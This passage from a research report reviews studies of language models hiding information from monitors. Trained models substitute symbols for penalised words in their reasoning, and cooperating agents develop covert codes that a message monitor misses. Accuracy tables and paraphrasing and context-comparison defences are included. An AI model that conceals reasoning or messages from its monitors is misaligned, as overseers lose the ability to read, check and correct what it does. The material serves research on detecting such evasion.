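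In these experiments, an auditor who read the prompts would have found the instruction to hide something, but training can produce a code without such an instruction. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised certain words in their written reasoning. On a coin-flip task, the model learned to use other symbols instead and was right 98% of the time. When the researchers inserted a fixed symbol at the start of its reasoning, accuracy fell to 55% or 56%, so the model was relying on the symbols to reach its answers. In a separate task, models also replaced names that had never been penalised.

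This is weaker evidence of concealment than it may sound. Only one of three final coin-flip runs converged, and the monitor just searched for words on a banned list. Schulz and colleagues argue that the reasoning stayed legible and wasn't hidden in innocent-looking text. A person could probably have worked out the substitutions, and an earlier version of the model would probably have given the symbols low probability.

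### Codes that agents work out together

Dineen and colleagues tested whether two agents could develop a code with no training and no instruction to create one. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to summarise a public report without revealing which one. The receiver then chose a connection to block, and both agents learned whether the choice was right. They scored as a team, so they had an incentive to share the secret anyway. A monitor checked every message against the report but couldn't see the agents' earlier exchanges.

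The table gives the receiver's accuracy after 60 rounds, averaged over ten games for each sender. GPT-5.6 Sol was always the receiver, and guessing would give 25%. The accuracy with history counts a message as a failure if the monitor rejected it.

| Sender | Accuracy with history | Accuracy without history | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
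| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Small differences in phrasing were enough to identify the connection. When the researchers gave the receiver a message that Sol had written for a different connection, it chose that other connection in all 160 tests. A fresh copy of the receiver could make little sense of the messages, so an auditor can't rely on a copy of the model to read them unless the copy also has the conversation history.

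Comparing contexts would suit this case unusually well. The public report was unrelated to the secret of which connection was malicious, so the wording of an honest summary should not depend on that secret. An auditor with the sender's weights and history could change the secret and check whether the wording changed too. GPT-5.6 is a closed model, so in practice only OpenAI or someone working with it could do this.

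Choosing one of four connections conveys at most 2 bits per message, so a 128-bit key would take at least 64 messages. The agents also repeated the same task and got immediate feedback, which made learning easier than it might be elsewhere. But even a short secret can matter, and agents that work together for a long time may exchange thousands of messages.

Dineen and colleagues also had another copy of Sol paraphrase the messages. Paraphrasing the final messages of pairs that had already developed a code lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. In three other games, the paraphrasing began with the first message, and the agents still learned to communicate, reaching 75% accuracy in one game and 87.5% in the other two. Some paraphrases also changed facts in the report.
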